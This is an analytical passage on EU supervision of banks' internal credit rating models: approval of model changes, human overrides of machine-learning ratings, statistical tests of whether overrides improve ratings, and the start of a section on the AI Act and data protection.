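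At present, a bank needs permission to change its methods for human overrides. Under the draft, it would only have to give two months' notice, unless the change crossed a capital threshold. For example, a bank could narrow the cases in which credit officers may downgrade a company, and the supervisor would have two months to object by reclassifying the change as material.

A bank would still need permission to change the model's design in a way that fundamentally alters its reliance on human judgement. It is not obvious which changes do this. For example, a bank that abolishes overrides for small firms is changing a rule about overrides, but it is also removing the last human judgement from those ratings.

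The EBA considered relying on the capital thresholds alone, but this would have cut the number of material changes over the previous three years by about 70%, which it judged excessive. It kept the triggers for changes in ranking because such changes may affect capital only at another stage of the economic cycle. It also accepts that fewer approvals mean supervisors tolerate more risk.

The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The draft takes effect only after the Commission adopts it and the EU's Official Journal publishes it. Until then, the 2014 criteria apply, and the June 2026 edition of the ECB's guide still refers to them.

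### Faster approval by the ECB

The ECB has changed how it handles model changes that need permission. Banks used to have to wait for the ECB's assessment, which often included an on-site investigation, before they could use a changed model. Reuters journalist Koranyi reported that this could force banks to run their old and new models in parallel for long periods.

Since 1 October 2026 a bank may implement a material change shortly after it submits a complete application. The ECB (2026) requires the bank's internal control function to confirm credibly that the changed model complies with the rules, and the bank must be ready to put the model into use. In cases it considers sensitive, the ECB can still make the bank wait for an on-site investigation.

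Until the ECB has investigated the new model on site, a floor keeps the bank's risk weights at no less than 98% of their current level. Suppose a new model would lower a portfolio's risk-weighted assets from €20 billion to €18 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, this would save €160 million in capital. Under the floor, the bank must still count €19.6 billion, so it saves only €32 million. If a bank extends an existing model to new exposures, the floor is 100% of current risk weights, so the bank saves nothing until the investigation.

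The case for the reform rests on the problems caused by slow approval under the old process. Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years. During that time, a bank might have to keep calculating capital with a model its validators had found defective, even if a corrected one was ready. If a machine-learning model had drifted, its replacement could also be out of date by the time it was approved.

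Supervisors were also short of time. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90% of them at the banks' own request. That left few investigations for models that looked suspicious, for example because their estimates were unusually low compared with those of other banks. The ECB also argues that its earlier review of internal models and the EBA's repair programme have improved the models and the functions that check them.

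The main worry is that a changed model may now affect capital and lending before anyone outside the bank has examined it. The consultancy KPMG expects the confirmation to come from a function such as internal audit or validation, and to require a substantive review instead of a signature. Managers have a reason to press the staff in these functions when a model would save capital. In the German loan data that Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied, validation inside the banks did not prevent estimates that were too low.

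The floor weakens that incentive, since the bank must wait for the investigation to get most of the saving. But it compares the new model with the old one, which may be wrong. Suppose a portfolio has become riskier, and a sound model would raise its average risk weight from 50% to 60%. A new model that gives 49% satisfies the floor exactly and leaves the bank with almost a fifth less capital than it needs. The floor also doesn't apply to lending decisions, which the bank bases on the new ratings from the first day. And the ECB's announcement does not define "current" risk weights for a bank that changes a model again before the first investigation. If each change lowered the base for the next, four changes could reduce risk weights by almost 8%.

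It is also unclear whether a bank's first move to machine learning counts as a sensitive case. The ECB has not clearly defined the term, according to KPMG, which expects supervisors to use their discretion especially where a bank's control functions have performed poorly. These models are hard to challenge, which is a good argument for investigating each bank's first one before it goes into use. Later changes to a model that the ECB has already examined seem better suited to the fast process.

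By early December 2026 the new process had been in force for only two months, too short for default data to show whether the models it admitted were sound. On-site investigations should provide evidence sooner, most usefully by showing how often the ECB finds material defects in models that a bank's own control function had confirmed. KPMG warns that an investigation could produce serious findings after a bank has implemented a change, and even force the bank to reverse it.

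## Overrides of a rating: what they are and how they are limited

In an override, a member of staff changes one borrower's rating, or an input to it, without changing the model. Changing the model would affect every borrower it rates. In the first example, moving a company from the 2% grade to the 1% grade would lower the capital for a €1 million loan by about €16,000. Banks therefore limit who can override a rating, for what reasons and by how much.

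### Input and output overrides

The ECB defines an override as a discretionary act of judgement that adjusts or replaces an input or output of the normal rating process. Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of €3 million, of which €2 million came from selling a warehouse. If a credit officer enters €1 million instead, because the gain from the sale will not recur, that is an input override. It is an output override if the officer keeps the reported profit but moves the company from grade 4 to grade 5. Changing an intermediate result, such as the model's score for the company's accounts, also counts as an override.

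The effect of an input override is hard to predict with boosted trees. Trees divide borrowers at thresholds, so cutting the profit to €1 million may cross no threshold and leave the score unchanged, or cross several and move the company three grades. Profit is also used to calculate other inputs, such as interest cover, so if the officer changes profit alone, the inputs will contradict each other. The ECB expects officers to apply input overrides consistently and to consider how the inputs are related. A bank could let officers change only the original accounting figure and have software recalculate every ratio that depends on it.

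### What does not count as an override

| Action | Example | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | A clerk entered debts of €50 million instead of €5 million | The bank corrects the record and runs the model again |
| Updating an input | The company files new accounts | The bank runs the model again |
| Answering a standard question in the model | An officer scores the company's management from 1 to 5 | The answer is an ordinary input |
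| Applying an automatic rule | The rating system downgrades every borrower more than 30 days late | The rule is part of the rating system |
| Adding a margin for uncertainty | The bank raises a grade's PD from 1.5% to 1.7% because old default records are incomplete | The grade stays the same, but its PD rises |
| Lending against policy | The bank lends to a company in grade 7 although its policy stops at grade 6 | None |

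Correcting an error involves no discretion, because the officer only restores the true figure. The furniture maker's €3 million was already correct, but the officer considered it misleading. A bank should still log corrections, because an officer could pass off a favourable adjustment as a correction.

The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) distinguish overrides from the judgement officers use to answer standard questions. Banks need clear criteria for the answers, so that different officers put similar borrowers in the same grade. An officer who replaces the answer the criteria call for has made an input override. If judgement is the main component of a rating, the ECB expects the bank to have different analysts independently re-rate a sample of borrowers.

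The margin for uncertainty, which the EBA calls a margin of conservatism, applies to a calibration segment, a group of borrowers whose PDs the bank estimates together. The EBA also requires extra caution for a single borrower whose data are missing or whose rating is out of date. The bank applies this caution by rule, without an officer's opinion of the borrower. Unlike these add-ons, which compensate for missing information, overrides generally bring in additional information. The ECB makes an exception for climate and environmental risks. If these are material and the bank lacks information about them, it should consider a cautious override of the final rating.

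The European Union's (2022) regulation on how supervisors assess the IRB approach distinguishes overrides from "exceptions", which are lending decisions that depart from the bank's credit policy. An exception does not change the PD or the capital requirement. Someone who wants a loan approved may prefer to upgrade the rating, because this brings the loan within policy and also lowers the capital requirement. The ECB expects banks to document exceptions too, and to report them to functions such as the credit risk control unit (CRCU), which should assess how these loans perform.

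A bank cannot avoid the rules on overrides by calling an override something else. The ECB considers a rating to have been overridden if it differs from the one the risk drivers would normally produce. The European Union (2021) applies a similar rule to specialised lending, where repayment depends on a particular project or asset. An officer who considers an extra risk driver for one such loan has made an override and must justify it.

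### The legal and supervisory rules

Article 172(3) of the CRR requires a bank to document when staff may override inputs or outputs and who is responsible for approving overrides. The bank must record each override and the people responsible, and analyse how the overridden exposures performed, including separately for each responsible person. The article sets no limit on the number or size of overrides.

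The more detailed rules in the 2022 regulation require banks to limit overrides. Supervisors check that the bank's policy states the permitted grounds for an override, its maximum extent and the stages of the rating process at which staff may make one. They also check that the bank keeps the information from before and after each override, and that the number of overrides and the reasons for them do not indicate a serious weakness in the model.

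Under the EBA's guidelines, a bank should limit overrides that lower a risk estimate but should not limit the scale of those that raise it. The bank should also set a maximum acceptable rate of overrides for each model. These expectations could conflict if officers made many justified downgrades. A bank can reconcile them by treating the maximum rate as a trigger for reviewing the model, while still allowing further downgrades.

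Overrides also affect borrowers whose own ratings were not overridden. The guidelines tell banks to calibrate PDs "after taking into account any overrides", as quoted in a question submitted to the EBA. Suppose a grade contains 1,000 companies that default at a rate of 1% a year, and officers upgrade another 100 into it that default at 2%. The grade's default rate rises to 1.09%, and over time so does the PD of all 1,100 companies. The question was about the difficulty of doing this calibration when a bank changes its model or override policy, because its old records do not show which overrides officers would have made under the new one.

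The guidelines may change. In a 2026 discussion paper, *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework*, the EBA proposed consolidating its rules and reconciling key definitions, but described these suggestions as very preliminary.

### Extra expectations for machine learning

The ECB expects overrides of machine-learning models to be exceptional, whether they change an input or an output. The machine-learning section of its guide also covers what staff should know and record.

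Everyone responsible for an override should consult explanation tools and have an in-depth understanding of the risk factors and criteria behind the original rating. The ECB advises banks to record which tools staff considered for each override. If the model uses many inputs, the record should describe the information that the model did not capture and explain its relevance to the borrower's creditworthiness. Staff should have comprehensive information on all of these inputs before changing any one of them.

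Taken literally, this is a lot to expect of an officer whose model has 300 inputs. A workable expectation might be that the officer knows which inputs most affected the rating and can reliably look up the rest.

The ECB regards very frequent or very large overrides, or many poor justifications for them, as a strong indicator that something may be wrong with the model's design, especially its complexity. Officers may be overriding the model because it is inaccurate, or because they cannot follow it and trust their own opinion instead. In the second case, simplifying the model might help even if its predictions are good. A low override rate does not prove that the model is good, because officers may have stopped checking its ratings.

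### Designing the authority to override

**Proposal and approval.** The person who knows the borrower best is often the lender who arranged the loan and wants a good rating. Under the 2022 regulation, supervisors therefore check that whoever gives final approval to a rating has no part in making or renewing loans and no pay linked to that work. The senior managers responsible for lending and for rating approval must also report to different members of the management body. A lender can still propose an override and supply the facts. The approver may know little about the company beyond what the lender has written, so this separation works poorly unless the proposal includes evidence the approver can check, such as a court filing.

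**Permitted reasons.** The EBA wants banks to give staff a predefined list of justifications wherever possible. This stops officers from upgrading a company for "strong management" when the model already includes a question about management. It also lets the bank count how often staff use each reason. If late payment by public authorities is the reason for 45 out of 60 overrides of construction firms' ratings, developers should consider adding it as a risk driver. Because a list cannot cover every event, a bank could send unlisted reasons to a more senior approver. Developers also need to update the list when they change the model. Once they make court claims an input, for example, a court claim should no longer be a standard reason for a downgrade.

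**Size.** Banks usually limit the harm from one bad judgement by capping overrides at a set number of notches, or steps between neighbouring grades. On a scale with PDs of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, a limit of two notches lets an officer cut a PD from 8% to 2%, or from 2% to 0.5%. Both changes cut the PD by three quarters, but the first is four times as large in percentage points, so a bank might allow only one notch for its weakest borrowers. The limit should also cover the effect of input overrides, or an officer could change the profit and debt figures until the model produced a grade four notches better. The bank should count notches from the model's current grade, because counting from last year's final rating would let an officer upgrade a company by two notches every year.

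The ECB agrees with the EBA that banks should be stricter about upgrades than about downgrades. An unjustified upgrade leaves the bank with too little capital, and lenders have more reason to ask for one. But this strictness can make PDs too high on average. Suppose a model rates 1,000 companies and its average PD is right, but the PD is one percentage point too low for 50 companies and one point too high for another 50. If officers correct only the PDs that are too low, the average becomes 0.05 points too high. The 50 companies whose PDs remain too high may also pay too much for their loans or fail to get one, because the use test requires banks to use their ratings in lending decisions. A bank can reduce this harm by requiring better evidence for upgrades rather than forbidding them.

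The 2022 regulation sets no separate expiry date for overrides, but letting each one lapse at the next rating review is a sensible default. The bank must review every rating at least every 12 months, and sooner if important new information arrives. Suppose an officer downgrades a company in June because it has lost a large customer. The following March, the company's accounts show lower sales, and the model raises the PD. If the downgrade stays in place, the bank counts the lost customer twice, even though the downgrade was correct in June.

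The EBA expects banks to monitor the rate of overrides for each calibration segment. If officers override 400 of 10,000 ratings, the overall rate is 4%, which is below a 5% threshold. But if 60 of those overrides are among the 300 construction firms, which form their own segment, the rate there is 20%. When a segment exceeds the threshold, someone should investigate both the model and the officers, since either could be at fault. The next section covers the statistics for telling whether the overrides improved the ratings.

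### Corporate and retail lending

A bank with 400 large corporate borrowers can have an analyst read each company's accounts, meet its managers and follow its industry. Overrides are worth the effort because each rating affects a large amount of capital, and a committee can discuss the difficult ones.

In automated retail lending, a bank may score a million card customers every month. If staff overrode only 1% of the ratings, they would have to justify 10,000 decisions a month, usually without any information about the customer that the model lacks. They would also gain little from each override. Under the capital formula for credit cards, with an LGD of 70%, moving a €2,000 balance from a PD of 2% to 1% lowers the capital requirement by about €30.

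The ECB considers overrides less likely in retail lending, where banks process information in a standard way and leave little room for discretion. Many justified changes to retail ratings are corrections of errors rather than overrides, for example when a customer's file contains another person's missed payments. If an analyst discovers a problem that affects thousands of customers, the bank should change the model or add a margin to the PDs. The 2022 regulation applies the same independence requirements to retail overrides as to overrides of company ratings.

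Small businesses fall in between. A model may rate a bakery automatically from its account transactions, while the branch manager knows that the baker is about to retire. A bank could rate most of these firms automatically and allow overrides only above a certain loan size or for a few listed events.

### What the model already reflects

The ECB allows overrides only to account for relevant information that the model's predefined components do not capture well, and the EBA made a similar recommendation in its 2023 report on machine learning. This differs slightly from Article 174(e) of the CRR, under which human judgement must take into account all relevant information "not considered by the model". The ECB's wording allows an override in some cases where the information is already a model input but is captured badly.

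The principle has a simple form in probability. A model's PD is an estimate for all borrowers with the same inputs. A new fact justifies an override if borrowers with those inputs and that fact default more or less often than the others. With odds defined as PD / (1 − PD), Bayes' rule gives

new odds = model's odds × P(fact | default, same inputs) / P(fact | no default, same inputs)

Suppose the model gives a company a PD of 2%, and the officer learns of a serious legal claim against it. If such claims are three times as common among similar companies that go on to default as among those that do not, the PD should rise to about 5.8%. But if the model already uses inputs that tend to change when a company faces a claim, the ratio among companies with the same inputs might be only 1.2, and the PD should then rise to 2.4%. An officer who still used a ratio of 3 would count part of the claim's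 effect twice. Banks rarely have enough data to calculate these ratios, so officers have to judge them, but the formula shows that they should compare the company with others that have the same model inputs.

### Four cases

Suppose a company has paid its loan instalments late three times and an officer wants to downgrade it. The model counts late payments and has already raised the PD from 2% to 4%, so a further downgrade to 8% would count them twice. If the latest payment was missed after the last rating, the bank should update the input and run the model again. If the officer believes the model gives late payments too little weight in general, the developers need to know, because the problem affects every borrower. An override is defensible only if the officer knows something unusual about these payments. For example, the company may have paid late because its payment provider's systems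 failed. The model counts the delay but cannot take the cause into account, so the officer could propose an upgrade with evidence from the provider.

Suppose a supplier sues a company with €20 million of equity for €8 million. This is the clearest case for an override, because the claim does not appear in the accounts and the model has no input for lawsuits. An officer who downgrades the company should record the court filing, the amount, any insurance and the likely date of a judgment. The downgrade should end when the case does or when the accounts include a provision for it. An override no longer applies if the bank concludes that the company is unlikely to pay its debts in full. The company is then in default, and the EBA's guidelines require the bank to set its probability of default to 100%.

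Suppose energy prices suddenly triple and a bank has lent to 800 bakeries. Last year's accounts do not reflect the increase, so the principle appears to allow officers to downgrade all 800. But the officers would all be acting on the same news, and some would downgrade their bakeries by one notch, some by three and some not at all. Two similar bakeries could end up with different ratings because they have different officers.

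The bank would do better to make one decision for the whole group. The EBA's guidelines list changes in the market among the reasons for a margin of conservatism. But the margin applies to a whole calibration segment, so unless bakeries have their own segment, the bank has to work out how to avoid penalising the other firms in theirs. The bank also has to consider whether its ratings are designed to move with the economy or to stay fairly stable through good and bad years, because the EBA expects each bank to apply its choice consistently. A bank with stable ratings should not downgrade a whole industry for a shock that will probably pass within months. Officers can still override the rating of a bakery that differs from the rest, such as one that has promised supermarkets fixed prices for two years.

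When an officer knows that a company has lost its biggest customer, they cannot tell how much of the effect a model with several hundred inputs already reflects. Shapley values may not show this, because receipts can fall for other reasons and the effect of one event can be spread over dozens of correlated inputs.

The officer can compare the ratings from before and after the company lost the customer. If the PD rose from 2% to 3.5% and nothing else important happened to the company, the model has probably picked up much of the effect. The officer should then estimate the company's total risk and compare it with the current rating. If the officer thinks a PD of about 4% is right, the rating needs little adjustment. A rule of "one notch down for a lost customer" would have raised the PD to around 7% on a scale where each grade doubles the risk. Comparing ratings over time is less useful when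 several things change at once.

If the officer cannot identify what the model missed, an upgrade is hard to justify, because the ECB expects the record of the override to include this. A downgrade is safer for the bank's capital but may harm the borrower, so a small, temporary downgrade with an early review seems reasonable.

Developers are better placed than officers to solve this problem. They could test how the rating responded when past borrowers lost a large customer, faced a lawsuit or changed their management, and give officers a short table of the results. The table might show, for example, that the rating usually reflects most of the effect of a lost customer within three months. It should also list the events that are too rare to test. If the developers cannot produce such a table even for common events, the bank has a good reason not to use the model for large companies, whose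 ratings depend most on officers' knowledge.

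## Measuring whether overrides improve ratings

Suppose a credit officer upgrades a company from a grade with a probability of default (PD) of 4% to one with a PD of 2%, and the company defaults eight months later. The default does not show that the upgrade was a mistake, because about two in every 100 companies correctly given a 2% PD would default within a year. Dirk Tasche, then at the UK's Financial Services Authority, argues in *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) that even when a company defaults just after an upgrade from nearly the worst grade to the best, the default could in principle be bad luck.

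When an officer upgrades a company from a PD of 4% to 2%, a later default is weak evidence against the upgrade, because default is only twice as likely at 4% as at 2%. Survival is even weaker evidence for it, because 98% of companies survive at a PD of 2% and 96% at 4%. If managers review only the upgrades that ended in default, every upgrade they see will look like a mistake, so the bank has to count the survivors too when it judges its officers.

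### The measures

| Measure | How the bank calculates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overridden ratings as a share of all ratings | Whether the overrides were right |
| Direction and size | Upgrades and downgrades, counted separately, and the average number of notches | Whether the overrides were right |
| Ranking power before and after | AUC of the model's grades and AUC of the final grades | Whether PDs are too high or too low overall |
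| Calibration of overridden borrowers | Their actual defaults, compared with the numbers expected from the original and the final PDs | Errors that nobody overrode |

Banks can define the override rate in different ways. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) define it as the number of customers with an override divided by the number in the validation sample. Overrides here include manual changes to inputs as well as to grades. Tasche counts only decisions in which the final grade differs from the model's grade. If an officer changes a company's profit figure and the grade stays the same, that is an override under the ECB's definition but not under Tasche's.

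Tasche recommends investigating a large imbalance between upgrades and downgrades. If most overrides are downgrades, the model's PDs may be too low. But a bank that restricts upgrades more tightly than downgrades, as European supervisors expect, will see more downgrades even if its PDs are right on average.

When a bank calculates the AUC from grades, a defaulter and a survivor in the same grade count as half a correctly ranked pair. Many banks use the accuracy ratio instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.80 is an accuracy ratio of 0.60. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* favours these two measures over the alternatives, partly because their uncertainty is easy to calculate. That uncertainty depends mainly on the number of defaulters.

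The change in AUC that overrides produce also depends almost entirely on the few overridden borrowers who default. Suppose a portfolio contains 100 defaulters and 9,900 survivors, which makes 990,000 pairs. If an officer's downgrade moves one future defaulter below 2,000 survivors, the final grades rank 2,000 more pairs correctly and the AUC rises by about 0.002. If an officer wrongly downgrades a survivor below 20 defaulters, only 20 pairs change.

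Supervisors expect banks to assess how much judgement adds to a rating system's performance, but the ECB's standard validation report gives only the AUC of the final grades. A bank has to calculate the AUC of the original grades separately. For input overrides, it has to rerun the model with the original inputs.

A bank also needs to check calibration, because the AUC measures only how well the ratings rank borrowers. Suppose no company is in the best grade and officers upgrade all of them by one notch. The AUC stays the same, but if each grade has twice the PD of the next better one, every company's PD is halved.

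### Counting defaults among 400 upgraded firms

Suppose staff upgrade 400 firms from a PD of 4% to 2%. The model's grade implies 16 defaults in the following year, and the staff's grade implies 8. In fact, 14 firms default.

If the firms default independently, the probability of exactly k defaults among n firms is

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × PD^k × (1 − PD)^(n − k)

| | PD of 4% (model) | PD of 2% (staff) |
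|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults | 16 | 8 |
| Probability of exactly 14 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Probability of 14 or more | 73% | 3.3% |

Fourteen defaults are 5.7 times as likely at a PD of 4% as at 2%. The factorials cancel, so the ratio is (0.04 / 0.02)^14 × (0.96 / 0.98)^386. If the two PDs were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the model was right is now about 85%.

However, fourteen defaults are almost exactly as likely at a PD of 3% as at 4%, so the staff may have been right that these firms were safer than the model predicted, but upgraded them too far.

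With 40 firms, the model's grade implies 1.6 defaults and the staff's grade 0.8.

| Defaults among 40 firms | Probability at a PD of 4% | Probability at a PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 45% |
| One | 33% | 36% |
| Two | 26% | 14% |
| Three or more | 21% | 5% |

One default is about equally likely under the staff's PD and a PD of 4%, and two defaults are less than twice as likely at 4%. A test at the usual 5% level would reject the staff's PD only after three or more defaults. If the true PD were 4%, that would happen in only about a fifth of years. Even with 400 firms, the test would fail to detect the error about a quarter of the time.

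Small groups of overrides are normal. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, examined loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks. The median grade contained 1,140 borrowers. If staff overrode 5% of them, the bank would have 57 overrides to study, counting both upgrades and downgrades.

### Bad years and pooled results

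These calculations ignore the correlation between defaults, so they understate the uncertainty. When Casellina and colleagues ran a binomial test that assumed independence, it flagged grades holding 16.7% of exposures as having PDs that were too low. The share fell to about 3% after they allowed for correlation between borrowers and between years.

Even if the staff were right, the 400 firms would have 14 or more defaults in about 18% of years, assuming the asset correlation that the capital formula gives for large companies with a PD of 2%. With that correlation, 14 defaults would be less than twice as likely at a PD of 4% as at 2%, so they would be little better as evidence than the result from 40 firms.

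The bank can recover some of the lost information by comparing the upgraded firms with other borrowers in the same year. Suppose firms that stayed in the 4% grade defaulted at a rate of 7%, and firms that the model itself had put in the 2% grade defaulted at 3.5%. The upgraded firms also defaulted at 3.5%, so they performed like other firms in the grade the staff chose, in a bad year for everyone. If the other two groups had defaulted at 4% and 2%, the year would have been normal and the upgrades would look too generous. The comparison works best within one industry, because recessions affect some industries more than others.

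A bank can also combine overrides of different sizes and directions into one total. For each overridden firm that defaults, it adds ln(final PD / original PD). For each one that survives, it adds ln((1 − final PD) / (1 − original PD)). A positive total supports the staff's PDs, and a negative one supports the model's. For the 400 firms, the total is about −1.7. Pooling overrides from several years also helps, although defaults in neighbouring years are not independent.

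A pooled total can hide differences between officers, and EU rules require banks to analyse overrides by the person responsible. But an officer who makes ten such upgrades a year would need 40 years to reach 400. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) warns that estimates of individual error rates are imprecise when each person has handled few cases. It adds that decisions reflect incentives as well as information. An officer whose upgrades turn out badly may have understood the companies well but wanted to keep them as customers. A bank can group officers by team, or overrides by stated reason, before drawing conclusions about individuals.

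### Tasche's bound on the override rate

With so few defaults, many banks watch the override rate instead and investigate when it passes a limit. The limit is often arbitrary. Tasche proposes deriving it from how well the model ranks borrowers, reasoning that a model that ranks them poorly needs more corrections.

Tasche treats an override as the correction of a wrong rating, so the share of wrong ratings is the highest override rate a sound process should need. Since nobody knows the right ratings, Tasche compares the model with a rating system that has perfect foresight, which would have only two grades, one for firms that will default and one for firms that will survive. Tasche divides the model's scale into a risky part and a safe part, and counts defaulters in the safe part and survivors in the risky part as wrongly rated.

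The position of the dividing line depends on the cost of each error. Tasche assumes that missing a defaulter costs more than turning away a sound borrower, in proportion to how much rarer defaulters are. The line then falls where a score is equally common among defaulters and survivors. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the line is halfway between their averages. With the averages d standard deviations apart, a share N(−d/2) of each group is on the wrong side, and the AUC is N(d/√2). Combining the two gives

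bound = N( −G(AUC) / √2 )

where N and G are the normal distribution function and its inverse, as in the capital formula.

| AUC | Accuracy ratio | Bound on the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 35.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 27.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 18.2% |

The bound uses only the ranking power of the model's original grades. Tasche proposes that the bank use the final grades at the end of the year to check that overrides have not significantly reduced the AUC. If the override rate exceeds the bound, either officers are making unnecessary changes or the model ranks borrowers less well than the bank believed. A rate below the bound supports no clear conclusion.

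A bank with too few defaults to measure an AUC can calculate the bound from its grades and their PDs, although the bound will be wrong if the PDs are. Suppose 30% of borrowers have a PD of 0.5%, 50% have a PD of 2% and 20% have a PD of 8%. The worst grade should then contain about 58% of future defaulters and 19% of survivors. Defaulters are over-represented only in that grade, so it is the only one that counts as risky, and the bound is about 20%.

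This example also shows how much the assumption of normal distributions matters. The three grades imply an AUC of 0.74, and the formula then gives 33% instead of 20%. The two methods agree much better in Tasche's own example, which has 17 grades. Even there, with an average PD of 1%, the bound drops from 31.7% to 20.6% when the accuracy ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.7, because one more grade changes sides.

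A more basic weakness is that the method counts chance outcomes as rating errors. Suppose a model already uses everything that can be known about its borrowers and has an AUC of 0.80. No override could improve it, yet the bound is 27.6%. In a portfolio of 10,000 firms with a default rate of 2%, that is about 2,760 "wrong" ratings. Only 55 of them belong to defaulters in the safe part of the scale. The rest belong to firms in the risky part that survived, as most risky firms do. Tasche accepts that officers could not identify most of these firms and therefore calls the figure an upper bound.

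The method also assumes that the model's PDs are right on average and that officers correct only serious errors. A bank that allows many one-notch changes could exceed the bound without having a serious problem. If a bank estimates an AUC of 0.80 from 60 defaults, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.73 and 0.87, which puts the bound between 21% and 33%.

The bound is therefore useful mainly as an outer limit. At an AUC of 0.80, officers could override a quarter of a boosted-tree model's ratings without exceeding it, although the ECB expects overrides of such models to be exceptional. A bank needs a much lower threshold for starting an investigation.

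### How lending decisions distort the evidence

Even a bank with many defaults sees only the outcomes of the loans it makes. Suppose officers downgrade 100 loan applicants from a PD of 2% to 8%, and the bank rejects 80 of them. It will never observe whether those 80 would have repaid. The other 20 probably got their loans because they offered good collateral or convinced someone that the officer was too pessimistic, so they do not represent the 80 it rejected. Upgraded applicants usually get their loans. The bank can therefore find out whether its officers are too generous, but it learns much less about whether they are too cautious.

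A bank can't observe whether the firms it rejected would have defaulted on its loans, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies this problem in simulations, where the researchers know the true outcome of every case, including those hidden from the algorithm. A bank could check a credit register to see whether rejected firms defaulted on loans from other lenders, or lend small amounts to a random few of them. The problem is smaller for existing borrowers, because the bank reviews their ratings every year and usually sees whether they later default.

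Ratings can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. As the ECB notes, banks can use ratings to set prices and to start collection calls before a borrower defaults. Suppose a model gives 100 existing borrowers a 2% probability of default and officers raise it to 8%. The bank then cuts their credit lines and starts collection calls early, and three default. The officers may have been right even though the result is closer to the model's prediction, because the early calls may have prevented five defaults. A higher interest rate after a downgrade can also push a weak company into default. A bank that records what it did after each override can at least compare firms it treated alike.

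Overrides may also enter the training data for the next model. Where defaults are scarce, a bank might train a model to reproduce its officers' final grades. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that fairly simple algorithms could replicate bank managers' final ratings of commercial loans with more than 95% accuracy. Officers would rarely override such a model because it would repeat their past decisions, including their mistakes. The override rate would fall even if the model predicted defaults no better than before. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) examines a similar problem in small consumer loans, where an XGBoost model inherits bias from earlier human decisions.

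Training on actual defaults avoids copying the grades, but the data still come from loans that people chose to make, on terms they set. Developers need the original inputs and the model's original grade for every borrower. Otherwise they may mistake an officer's adjusted profit figure for one from the accounts.

### Random reviews and blind ratings

Override statistics cover only the ratings that officers chose to change. When an officer leaves a rating alone, the bank's records usually do not show whether the officer checked it and agreed or never looked. Reviewing a random sample of ratings fills this gap. Suppose officers override 2% of ratings, but independent analysts reviewing 300 ratings chosen at random would override 30 of them, or 10%. Either the officers miss at least four out of five errors, or the analysts intervene too readily. Later defaults may help to show which, but with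 only 30 cases a year this will take a long time. The bank can use the analysts' reasons sooner. If 20 of the 30 overrides concern lawsuits, for example, it can check the court records immediately.

In a blind rating, an officer records a grade before seeing the model's. This prevents the model's grade from influencing the officer and gives the bank a human grade for every borrower in the sample. The bank can then compare the AUCs of the model's grades, the officers' blind grades and the final grades. Suppose these are 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80. The officers alone rank borrowers less well than the model, and their overrides do not improve the AUC. Their blind grades may still contain useful information, however. If averaging them with the model's grades raises the AUC to 0.82, the officers have information that is missing from the model, and the bank should look for a better way to combine their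 knowledge with the model's results.

Blind ratings take time, so a bank would probably reserve them for a sample of its larger borrowers. Defaults among these are rare, so the bank may have to use earlier signs of trouble, such as late payments. It can also check whether the model moves towards the officer's grade when a firm's new financial accounts arrive. For this check, it needs to compare overridden firms with others that started in the same grade, because firms with an unusually bad rating one year tend to get a better one the next, even without an override.

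The cleanest experiment would be to apply a randomly chosen half of the proposed overrides and compare outcomes between the two halves. This would separate the officers' ability to predict outcomes from the effect of changed loan terms. But the bank would have to deliberately ignore relevant information about some borrowers, which is hard to reconcile with Article 174(e) of the CRR. Random reviews and blind ratings avoid this problem because they need not affect the rating the bank uses.

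### Reading a very low or very high rate

Suppose a bank has rated 5,000 companies with boosted trees and nobody has overridden a rating all year. However good the model is, if even 1% of the companies had an important lawsuit, a change of owner or some other event outside the model, officers had about 50 cases to consider. Some may not have justified a different grade, but it is hard to believe that none did. More likely, officers are not checking, the approval process is too burdensome, or staff are recording overrides as corrections of errors. The bank can test whether officers are checking by slipping a few invented files with obvious problems into their work.

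In a portfolio of a million credit cards, a rate near zero would be unremarkable.

A very high override rate shows that officers and the model often disagree, but not which of them is right. If officers override 20% of ratings and the final grades rank borrowers clearly better than the model's grades do, the model is probably missing something. If the final grades are no better, the ECB expects the bank to review its override policy and tighten the criteria. Tighter criteria would be the wrong response if the overrides were good but the bank had too few defaults to show it. In that case, reviewing a random sample of overrides is a better first step than lowering the limit on overrides.

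A sudden change in the override rate is often more informative than its level. If the rate jumps from 3% to 12% within a quarter, the bank can check whether the jump coincided with a new model version, a new manager or an economic shock, long before it knows which borrowers will default.

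## Human oversight under the AI Act and data protection law

Banks use overrides to make the estimate of each borrower's probability of default (PD) more accurate, so that they hold enough capital. When the borrower is a person, EU law also uses human control to protect that person from a mistaken or unfair decision. The EBA acknowledged in its 2023 report that the capital rules do not have this second purpose. Legislators designed them to make banks hold capital in line with their risks, not to prevent unlawful discrimination.

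The same control can serve the first purpose but not the second. Suppose a grade contains 10,000 consumers with a PD of 3%, and 300 of them default in a year. Validators compare the PD with the default rate and find nothing wrong. But only five of the 500 borrowers from an ethnic minority default, a rate of 1%, compared with 3.1% of the other 9,500. The errors for the two groups cancel out, so the bank's capital is about right. The 500 may still be paying interest based on three times their real risk, and the bank may have refused loans to others like them. Adding a margin of conservatism to the grade's PD would make the bank safer but leave this group worse off.

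To find the error, validators have to split the defaults by ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as sensitive information. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

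### Which credit models are high-risk

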